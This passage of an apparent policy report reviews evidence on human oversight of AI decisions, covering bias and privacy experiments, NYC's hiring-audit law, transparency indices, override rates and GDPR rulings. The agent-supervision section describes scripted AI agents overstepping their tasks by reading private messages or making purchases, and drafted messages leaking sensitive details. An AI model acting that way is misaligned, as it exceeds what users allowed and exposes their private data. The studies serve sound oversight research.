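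The two figures apply to different situations. A bank that gives its loan officers a program can expect them to do better than before. A bank that already has a good program and adds an officer to check it may get worse decisions on average, which fits Green's objection that agencies ask staff to judge a tool that predicts better than they do. But the reviews pool speed, accuracy and creative quality into one scale, so they cannot show whether overseers prevent the few errors that do the most harm. An overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they catch those errors.

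### Discrimination in hiring and lending

Bias is harder to catch than a misread scan because a single biased recommendation can look reasonable. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist biased recommendations. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany for *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*.

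The experiment needed applicants whose real performance the researchers knew. They first asked 528 members of the public to add up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes, and then decide how much of a small loan to repay. The researchers used these results to train programs that predicted who would do well. A "fair" version ignored gender and nationality, while a discriminatory version used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

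Each professional then made twelve choices between two applicants and earned more if the chosen applicants had performed well. One group of 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair program and 477 had the discriminatory one. The programs graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic, so a professional could see that an applicant had lost marks for being a woman. The researchers also told the group with the discriminatory program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

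The professionals followed neither program closely. Even when a program rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They followed the discriminatory program as often as the fair one, despite the warning. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

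The Commission's summaries emphasize different parts of this result. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, while EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reported that they were just as likely to follow it whether or not it was fair. Both are accurate, but someone who read only the second might think the professionals approved whatever the program recommended.

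The programs had little influence on any single choice but shifted the overall pattern. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair program removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. The discriminatory program made the professionals less likely to choose Italians.

Its effect on gender bias is less clear. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues from the same team, concludes that the discriminatory program turned a bias against men into a bias against women. The results chapter of the 2025 report more cautiously describes a reduced bias against men, with a reversal among male professionals. The safest reading is that the program pushed choices towards men, and that whether women ended up at a disadvantage depended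 on who was choosing.

The lenders' earnings are another measure of their judgement. Lenders with the discriminatory program recovered an average of 110 units on a loan of 100, but would have recovered 120 by following every recommendation. Those with the fair program recovered 107 and would have recovered 115. Lenders with no AI recovered 109, about the same as if they had chosen at random. These figures may overstate the programs' performance, because the researchers did not test them on a separate set of applicants. Even so, the professionals overrode the programs often but not selectively, rejecting many useful recommendations while still letting some of the bias through.

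Thirteen of the professionals took part in follow-up interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer, and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Sterz and colleagues' condition that overseers must want to reduce the risk is hard to meet if overseers believe their job is to serve a company that benefits from ignoring it.

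### Privacy leaks in messages drafted by AI

An AI agent that answers someone's email can read their calendar, notes and old messages, and may repeat something in them that the recipient should not know. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, tested whether people notice such leaks. They defined a leak using contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy is violated when information flows against the norms of the setting where it was shared. For example, a therapist can record a patient's progress in their notes but should not post about it on Facebook.

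Each of the 300 participants imagined one of six situations, such as posting about a trip or answering a message from their mother about work. They wrote a message and then read one by an AI agent. They could say that they preferred their own message or the agent's, or that both were good. The researchers mentioned privacy only afterwards, when they listed the sensitive details in the agent's message and asked how harmful disclosing each one would be.

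For each participant, Zhang and colleagues then calculated what share of the details that person considered harmful appeared in a message. The average was 15.7 per cent in the participants' own drafts. In the messages they chose, it rose to 38.4 per cent when the agent's leaks counted only if the participant preferred its message, and to 55.0 per cent when "both are good" also counted as acceptance. The researchers favour the higher figure because an agent would normally send its own draft unless the user objected. The lower figure would be more accurate for a product that sent a message only when the user deliberately chose it.

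Just over half the participants preferred their own draft, but many did so because the agent's message did not sound like them. Only 85 people (28.3 per cent) rejected the agent's message and gave privacy as a reason. Some people avoided the leak only because they disliked the tone, so much of this protection could disappear if the agent's writing style improved.

The experiment has several limits. The researchers chose six cases in which the agent had leaked every sensitive detail, so the results do not show how often agents leak, or how often people would reject a harmless message. The messages came from older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The participants were ordinary users judging their own interests, and a trained reviewer told to look for personal data might do much better. Participants also could not edit the agent's message, as many people would to fix one bad sentence. They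 rated the harm after the researchers had pointed out each leak, which may have made some details seem more sensitive.

Another limitation, with the opposite effect, is that participants wrote their own message first, which made them think about what to include. Someone who uses an agent to save time would skip that step.

### Follow-ups with agents that act

Newer experiments study oversight of actions rather than messages. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Yan scripted the actions, so the results do not depend on how well any particular model performs.

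Each participant used one of three systems. The first asked them to approve every action. In the second, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. In the third, participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including access to private information.

| System | Average number of requests for approval | Unnecessary actions blocked | Participants who approved reading private messages when asked |
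|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 60% | 12 of 34 |
| Model refers doubtful actions | 10 | 54% | 19 of 44 |
| Standing rules | 11 | 40% | 17 of 23 |

People who had to approve each action had a detection rate of 60 per cent and blocked about 6 per cent of the necessary actions. Overall, they roughly halved the number of errors. About a third of them still let the agent read private messages it did not need, and the same number let it read their bank transactions.

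The model in the second system referred all seven unnecessary actions to the participants, who approved nearly half of them. Finding the doubtful actions was not enough, because the participants still had to recognise why those actions were doubtful.

Standing rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because participants rarely used them to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. For private information, ten of the 35 participants chose "never", so the system blocked those actions whether or not they were paying attention later. Participants felt equally in control with all three systems, so a company would learn little by asking its users whether oversight was working.

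Yan could not show that every approval was a mistake. Yan defined unnecessary actions by what the task required, but some people may have been happy for an agent to check their bank balance while planning a trip. The experiment involved no real messages or money. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the standing-rules group, so comparisons with that group are less reliable.

Supervision did better against manipulative websites. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people completed some online tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent completing others. The sites contained 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as a box ticked in advance to share the user's data. People avoided such pre-set choices 80 per cent of the time when supervising the agent, compared with 33 per cent when doing the tasks themselves. They also avoided designs that pressed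 users to disclose information more often when supervising, 50 per cent of the time compared with 25 per cent. They avoided two designs less often when supervising, one of which was forced registration.

However, the supervisors noticed fewer of the manipulations. They tended to watch the agent rather than the page, and often avoided a trap by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected. Stopping had no downside in the experiment, but someone who needs to book a flight would have a reason to continue. The researchers had also chosen the most cautious agent they had tested, which paused by itself before some sensitive steps, so the improvement was partly due to the agent. The individual percentages are rough because each design had only about ten people per condition.

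### What happens when researchers try to improve oversight

Explanations are the most obvious remedy, and Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act are based on the assumption that overseers who understand an output will use it better. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) describes an online experiment, co-authored by Walter, in which a simple explanation of a biased program helped more participants identify the bias but did not improve their decisions on average. The result was similar for the Joint Research Centre's professionals. The grades on their screens showed how gender and nationality counted, but they followed the discriminatory program just as often.

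A 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI in experiments where the AI's advice came with an explanation. But the researchers acknowledge that these experiments may differ from the others in other ways too. Explanations could also raise average performance by persuading people to accept more advice, right or wrong, if most of it is right. That would improve a bank's overall results without helping an applicant whose score was wrong.

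There is better evidence that feedback helps. In the experiment Walter describes, people who learned how their earlier decisions had turned out got better at identifying bias and at making decisions. But somebody has to know the right answer to give such feedback. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and someone who approves an email that reveals private information may not hear about the consequences. Feedback is therefore scarcest for wrongful refusals and leaks, the errors oversight is supposed to protect people from.

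Vicente and Matute (2026) found in an experiment, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, that telling people the AI could be wrong gave them some protection against its bias. Those who used the AI still made more errors than those who did the task without help. Vicente and Matute found no significant difference between an AI that raised false alarms and one that missed cases.

The evidence on training is weaker. All the clinicians in the knee trial received the same instruction, so the trial shows that automation bias can persist after a briefing but not how much worse it would have been without one. A short briefing is also a poor substitute for the months of practice a regulator might require of a professional overseer.

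*Check the box!*, a study of AI tools that shortlist job applicants, found that how thoroughly people verified the tool's output affected the quality of their decisions, so the caseload an employer sets also matters.

Another approach is to hide some of the AI's outputs. Wang and colleagues found that clinicians did better without the AI in a middle range where it was uncertain. They estimated that withholding diagnoses more likely to mislead than to help would reduce automation bias by 41.7 per cent. They calculated this by substituting each clinician's unaided answers for those scans, and did not test the method on clinicians. Another simulation, in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, found that suppression helped more when people were better at the task than the program, and that showing every output gave more accurate results when the program was better.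 A hospital or bank would therefore need to know whether its staff or the program was better before choosing, and most would have to run a test to find out.

None of these remedies has a pooled estimate of its effect. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, an October 2026 survey of review articles, found that the reviews generally recommended remedies without combining tests of whether they work. The survey notes that individual tests exist. But a standards body that wanted to prescribe training or explanations for overseers would have little basis for saying how many more errors the overseers would catch.

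### From the laboratory to the workplace

One of the main differences between these experiments and ordinary work is how often the AI is wrong. It was wrong in about 9 per cent of the knee readings, 30 per cent of the later mammograms and 39 per cent of the actions in Yan's simulated day. Researchers need frequent errors to get measurable results in a short session. An overseer at a bank with a good program might see one serious error a week, and staying alert for something so rare is a different task. When errors are rare, each false override also matters more, as the invented example shows.

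Other differences could make real overseers better than participants in an experiment. They have more at stake, and they can call an applicant, ask a colleague or open the original file. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people recruited through online task platforms tended to gain less from AI than other participants, so studies that rely on them may understate what professionals can do. Walter also cites a study of a real workplace in which staff overruled many wrong scores.

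The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had relevant jobs, but the experiment did not test them on their usual work. They judged strangers from six facts about each, and "performance" meant adding numbers or repaying a small loan. The finding that people did not follow a program less when they knew it discriminated probably generalises best, because it compares groups who faced the same artificial task. The 55 per cent figure generalises much less well, because a recruiter who uses the same tool every day, under a manager who expects staff to follow its advice, might agree with it far more often.

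Experiments also depend on the researcher knowing which outputs are wrong. Surgery can show whether a ligament is torn, but fairness is harder to judge because people disagree about it and, as Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the understanding of it can change over time. Privacy has the same difficulty, since Zhang and colleagues' participants disagreed about which details were harmful to disclose. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that, for now, calling an expert witness is the only workable way to prove automation bias in a particular case.

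## What audits and records show about compliance

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-documented case of how employers and officials behave once an AI duty takes effect. Enforcement began in July 2023, so researchers and state auditors have had time to check which employers publish the required bias audits and notify candidates.

### How many employers published anything

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices in the autumn of 2023, as a job seeker might. Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. Of 391 employers, 18 (5 per cent) had published an audit and 13 (3 per cent) a notice. Among the 267 advertising jobs in the city, 14 had an audit and 12 a notice.

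These figures do not mean that 95 per cent of the employers broke the law. An employer may have no audit because it uses no covered tool, which is legal, or because it decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool falls outside the law. It may also be violating the law by using a covered tool without an audit, either because it has never heard of the law or because it is still waiting for an auditor. Other employers may have commissioned an audit but not published it, or posted it where nobody would look. Employers may also send notices by email or post, which the students would not have seen because they did not submit applications. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

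The 5 per cent is not a reliable minimum either, since a cautious employer may publish an audit it doesn't need. One company in the study posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. The sample also consisted largely of employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

When the researchers emailed the employers to check their results, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes other employers that avoided the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. Candidates at these companies are not assessed by the tools, but no law requires the companies to publish the selection rates of their human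 recruiters, so nobody can tell whether the candidates are better off.

A longer search found more audits but did not change the overall picture much. For *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), six researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to November 2024. They found 44 documents covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although more than 98 per cent of those companies use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap does not show how many companies broke it. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers and auditors overwrote earlier audits by posting new ones at the same web address.

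### What the published audits reveal

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audit reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below the federal warning level of 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that, in their experience, many if not most of the tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

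Employers have a financial reason to publish selectively. Posting a ratio of 0.6 gives rejected candidates evidence for a discrimination case, while an employer that posts nothing risks a fine only if somebody notices. Fines accrue daily, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case can cost far more. The researchers could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, though they found one that had taken down an audit with two ratios below 0.8 and did not answer their questions.

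The published ratios can also mislead because many applicants do not state their sex or ethnicity. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, for example, 200 might leave the question blank.

| Applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated their sex | 160 of 400 (40%) | 136 of 400 (34%) | 0.85 |
| Did not state it | 45 of 100 (45%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.33 |
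| Everyone | 205 of 500 (41%) | 151 of 500 (30.2%) | 0.74 |

The auditor sees only the first row and reports a ratio of 0.85, but the true ratio is 0.74. Gerchick and colleagues found that the ratios for many of the audited tools could fall below 0.8 once they allowed for what the missing data might contain. However, the people who left the question blank may have fared no differently from the rest. Requiring everyone to answer would supply the missing data but also give employers more sensitive information.

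The city's rules also let an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, because ratios based on a handful of people are unstable. In the reports Wright and colleagues read, this removed 20 per cent of the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who sell auditing software, also list data reliability and the range of groups covered among the law's problems.

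Candidates learned even less about their own data. Only three of the notices mentioned the types of data the employer collected and used, so someone worried that a video interview program was analysing their face would usually have had to ask.

Even complete audits from every employer would not show whether the law had made hiring fairer, because employers published no comparable ratios before 2023. The employers that publish now are also not a random sample. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law is reducing discrimination or increasing it.

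### Why so few people complained

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly through complaints. Its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page invites people to report an employer that "used an AEDT" (the law's term for a covered tool) without meeting its duties. But a rejected candidate would normally learn about the tool from the employer's notice, and an employer that ignores the law or considers itself exempt does not send one.

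In June 2025 the department's then commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Mayuga also said that it had no expertise in AI or discrimination, had received no new money for this work and took an "education-first approach".

In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller published an audit of the first two years of enforcement of Local Law 144. To test whether complaints reached the city department that enforces it, the auditors called the city's 311 hotline, posing as members of the public with a complaint about a hiring tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of these calls never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local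 Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. When complaints are lost in this way, a low number of them is not evidence that violations are rare.

### One problem or seventeen

The department's staff had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results.

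The auditors counted 17 potential violations among the 32 companies, but one company may account for several, so the share of companies with a potential violation may be lower than 53 per cent. Nobody has established in a hearing that any of them broke the law. All 32 were on lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The auditors therefore checked employers that had made some effort to comply, and their figures don't cover those that published no audit.

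The comparison is much better evidence about the department than about employers, because both teams looked at the same companies. The department had a written procedure for such reviews and an arrangement to consult the city's technology office, but DLA Piper reports that the department's staff used neither when deciding whether a company might have violated the law.

Accounts differ on how much more the department could have done. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively or to demand documents. Timko and Schmidt, who advise employers, report that in the auditors' view the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely used it. The department's review of 32 companies shows that it can at least examine what employers have made public. It is less clear whether it can compel an employer that has published nothing to explain why, and that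 power matters more for catching violations.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the auditors' thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, technical help with its reviews, and interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. It declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified, though it might look at some of them.

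What the department refused to do matters more than what it promised. It promised to handle complaints better, which helps only candidates who already suspect that a tool rejected them. The department also has little basis for its confidence that non-compliance is not widespread. It received few complaints because its hotline lost most of them, and it found one problem where auditors found 17.

### Enforcement in 2026

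The department has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, Samuel Levine, and more money. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, Levine (2026) told the City Council in May that the department would have 561 authorised posts, the most in its history, although only 409 people then worked there. Levine listed cases against delivery apps, a storage company, employment agencies and a car dealer. Neither that list nor the one Levine gave in March includes a case under Local Law 144. Testimony at a budget hearing does not cover every case, but Levine would probably have mentioned a first penalty under a well-known AI law.

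In August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described enforcement as "quiet" and warned employers not to mistake this for safety. But by autumn, Levine had set out a strategy on AI that stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) names algorithmic decision-making as an early focus of the department, reports that it has a new research and analytics division for complex investigations, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. If the division's investigators turn to hiring, the record of the first three years will be a poor guide to future enforcement.

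### What governments record about their own AI

New York's experience suggests that public agencies have much the same difficulty keeping records as private companies, even though they do not fear competitors or discrimination suits in quite the same way. In 2023 the Comptroller's auditors criticised how New York City governed its own use of AI. In August 2026 they reported that the city had only partially implemented each of their three recommendations, according to Smart Cities Dive. It had not finished setting requirements for approving AI tools or procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias.

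The city also has no complete inventory of the AI its agencies use. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes the auditors' recurring concern that agencies report their own tools and that some risk assessments are voluntary. The city's technology office replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That may be progress, but many tools could still be missing from the report. The City Council has required a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess agencies' tools and take complaints from the public. The office was due by June 2026. By August, the city had budgeted for six posts but announced nothing further about the office's work.

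*New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) found that only 13 of roughly 100 state agencies publicly reported AI that could "directly impact the public". The other agencies may use no such AI, but each agency decided for itself what counted as a direct impact, and critics told Zou that the state's guidelines were too ambiguous. As with employers, this is null compliance, because the lack of a report does not show whether an agency complied.

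The federal government has published inventories of its AI uses for longer. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined 20 agencies' inventories in December 2023 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. A year later, the consolidated inventory listed more than 1,700 uses of AI, and agencies classed 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety. The White House has since replaced that category with "high-impact" AI in memorandum M-25-21, so a change in the number of uses in this category after 2025 could reflect the new definition as much as any change in what agencies do.

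The memorandum's waivers, which let an agency keep using a high-impact system without the required safeguards, are just as hard to interpret. An agency with no waivers may have tested every system and trained every operator, or it may have decided that none of its systems was a "principal basis" for any decision and so needed no waiver. A long list of waivers could come from a careless agency or an unusually honest one. To tell these cases apart, an auditor would have to start from the agency's decisions about people, such as refusing a benefit, and work back to the software involved.

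Even incomplete inventories are useful for privacy. A person who finds a fraud-detection program listed can ask what data it uses, and a journalist can ask why a publicly known program is missing.

### Transparency among model developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published since 2023 by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers of general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover how a company built its model, including the data, labour and computing power it used; what the model can do and what risks it carries; and how the company distributes the model and monitors its use. A company gets a point for disclosing the information, whatever the information reveals. On an indicator about data sources, a developer that disclosed training on private medical records would score higher than one that used only licensed books but did not say so.

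In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues report that companies' average score fell to about 40, after rising from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and what happens once people use their models. Disclosures about training data and use matter most to people who want to know whether a company trained a model on their posts or stored their conversations.

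Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. The researchers added harder indicators on how companies acquire data and monitor use, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The three averages therefore aren't directly comparable, and the 18-point drop overstates how much any one company reduced its disclosures. Still, the drop gives no reason to expect that transparency will keep improving by itself.

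A provider can score low on the index and still comply with the EU's AI Act, because the index counts only public information and Article 53 lets providers keep much of their documentation from the public. The Act began requiring a public summary of training content for new models in August 2025, a few months before the index's third edition appeared. Later editions should give a better idea of whether a legal duty leads providers to disclose what they did not disclose voluntarily.

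### How often officials override a program

Records of overrides come closest to showing how human oversight works in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on a questionnaire. The profile determined what help a person could get, and people in the third could get very little. Clerks could change the profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that they did so in 0.58 per cent of cases.

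On its own, that figure is compatible with excellent oversight. If the program had put only six people in 1,000 into the wrong profile, the clerks could have caught every error. If it had misplaced 100, they could have caught at most 6 per cent of the errors. An override rate thus sets an upper limit on how many errors the staff corrected. The Polish clerks must have missed more than half the errors if the program misplaced more than 12 people in 1,000.

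The questionnaire sorted people with very different lives into three groups, so it probably made more mistakes than that, though nobody measured its error rate. Evidence about the clerks' work supports the same conclusion. Niklas later wrote that the clerks had little time to consider each case, feared trouble with their supervisors if they changed a profile, and believed that the program was objective. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had the causal power to correct a profile but lacked other conditions for effective oversight.

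US judges, by contrast, often depart from risk scores. Frequent disagreement shows that they are exercising judgement, but not that their judgement is good. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have misbehaved if released, so the researchers compared judges who handled similar cases but released different shares of defendants. When overriding the algorithm, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than it would have done, and most of these did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent beat it on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they made better use of information that the algorithm did not have.

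An agency that set a target for overrides would therefore risk getting more mistaken ones. The average also obscures the few judges whose overrides protect people. A court that wanted better oversight would benefit from learning what those judges consider.

Override rates also change over time. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consult a risk assessment. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that judges changed how they set bail at first, then drifted back towards their old habits. An audit in the first year would therefore have found a different rate of agreement with the tool than a later one.

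Employers and agencies could make these records more informative at modest cost by having independent reviewers, who cannot see the program's output, reassess a random sample of the cases that staff left unchanged. They could then estimate how many errors the staff had missed. The Polish job centres would have needed to recheck a few hundred profiles to learn whether the 0.58 per cent rate of changes meant that the program was good or that clerks had stopped checking its results.

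## Court rulings and regulators' decisions on automated decisions and personal data

A rejected applicant in New York depends on a city department to act on a complaint. Under the GDPR, people in the EU can complain to a data protection authority and also go to court. Some have gone to court over credit scores, phone contracts and lost driving work, and judges have had to decide what human intervention and an explanation mean in each case. Regulators in the EU and the United States have penalised companies that build or use AI for misusing personal data, mostly under rules that predate the AI Act.

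### What Articles 22 and 15 of the GDPR give a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the GDPR's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) reads the article as a prohibition in principle, so a bank can violate it even if no applicant complains.

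The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may make a solely automated decision if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the organisation;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The Court expects a national law to guarantee the same rights. If the bank's program refused the loan applicant under the contract exception, she could insist that an employee look at her case, though the employee could still refuse the loan.

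Article 22 also bars solely automated decisions from relying on health data or other specially protected categories unless the person affected has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest, with safeguards in both cases. An illness inferred from pharmacy payments would probably count as health data. The restriction no longer applies if a human genuinely makes the decision, but the GDPR's general limits on health data still do.

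Article 15(1)(h) also gives people the right to learn, on request, whether an automated decision has taken place, and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the expected consequences. Because this right is tied to Article 22, an organisation can argue that it does not have to explain the logic if the decision was not solely automated.

### When a credit score is already a decision

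SCHUFA is a German company that rates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

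That last argument could have left her with no effective right against anyone. If the score was only preparation for a decision, Article 22 would not have applied to SCHUFA. The bank could have avoided the article by having an employee sign the refusal. Even if the article applied to the bank, the bank generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so it could not have explained it.

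The CJEU closed this gap in December 2023 by ruling that an agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". It reasoned that a "decision" can include the result of a creditworthiness calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

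A bank employee's signature no longer removes the protection, because the relevant decision comes before the file reaches the employee. The applicant can also ask for an explanation from the agency, which is the one that has the information.

The ruling's reach is less clear. The Court did not define "draws strongly". It also relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). In another case, someone would have to prove how much weight the lender gave the score, and the lender holds most of the evidence, as does an employer using a hiring tool in Colorado.

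The Court's reasoning about circumvention also concerned three parties: the applicant, the agency and the bank. If a bank instead runs its own scoring program and has an officer sign each refusal, the broad reading of "decision" might still cover its scores. But the bank has the information needed for an explanation, so that part of the Court's argument does not apply. The Court also did not rule on hiring, though a vendor that scores job candidates for an employer looks much like SCHUFA.

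Credit scoring can still be legal after the judgment, but SCHUFA needs one of the three exceptions. The contract exception fits poorly because the borrower's contract is with the bank. The German court had identified only one national provision that might authorise the scores, and it doubted that the provision was valid because it regulates the use of scores, not their production. The Court of Justice left that question to the German court, which would also have to check that the processing met the GDPR's other conditions.

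### A reviewer who hardly reviews

Eight months earlier, in April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had ruled on a more direct form of nominal oversight. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. The company said that members of its risk team had examined the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court considered the closures solely automated because Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic.

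Uber then had to explain the logic behind the decisions. It did not fully comply, and later that year a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

The judges looked at what Uber's staff had actually done, which is what Langer and colleagues would want from an empirical test of oversight. The burden fell on Uber because it had the records. But the drivers had already lost their work and spent years in court by the time of the ruling, which gave them an explanation and a basis for challenging the closures but did not clear them of fraud.

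The two cases block different ways of avoiding the rules on automated decisions. In Amsterdam, a person supposedly reviewed the output but contributed almost nothing. In *SCHUFA*, the agency would have made an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on its score, even if a bank employee had considered the file carefully.

### An explanation without the algorithm

An Austrian mobile operator refused a woman known as CK a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) records how long it took her to find out anything about the assessment.

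The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the logic. The firm challenged the order, citing trade secrets, but lost in October 2019. The judgment became final, yet the firm disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the firm had already told her enough, so she went back to court. The Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the firm should disclose.

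There were also clear signs that the information she had received was wrong. The firm showed her a score indicating very good credit, yet she had lost the contract because of an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The firm had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which explained neither the score nor the assessment.

The expert proposed that the firm disclose the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value it assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check the answers, the firm would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule over twelve months.

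In February 2025 the Court of Justice chose a different standard. A person is entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and must be able to understand which of her personal data the firm used. The firm must provide this explanation even if its system is complex. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough, because most people could not understand either.

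The Court suggested that it may be enough to show how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose the phone customer had moved house three times in two years. The firm might tell her that her score would have passed if she had moved only once. She could then check the firm's count of her moves and dispute it if it was wrong.

This kind of explanation has a weakness, because the firm chooses which change to mention when several might each have reversed the refusal. It could describe the moves and leave out an inference about her health. The Court limits this by requiring that she understand which data went into the decision, but she would need some reason to suspect an omission before she challenged it.

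The word "actually" matters most for her own case, because it means the firm must explain the assessment that led to the refusal and how it differed from the favourable score it showed her. A general description of how credit scoring works would not meet this standard.

The Court ruled that a firm cannot decide for itself to withhold information as a trade secret. It must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the scores on the expert's list. The Court also ruled that the GDPR precludes an Austrian law that generally denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret.

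The European procedure lets an independent authority or court examine trade secrets that a company withholds, though authorities and courts will need enough technical skill to judge what they receive. Colorado's new Act has no equivalent review.

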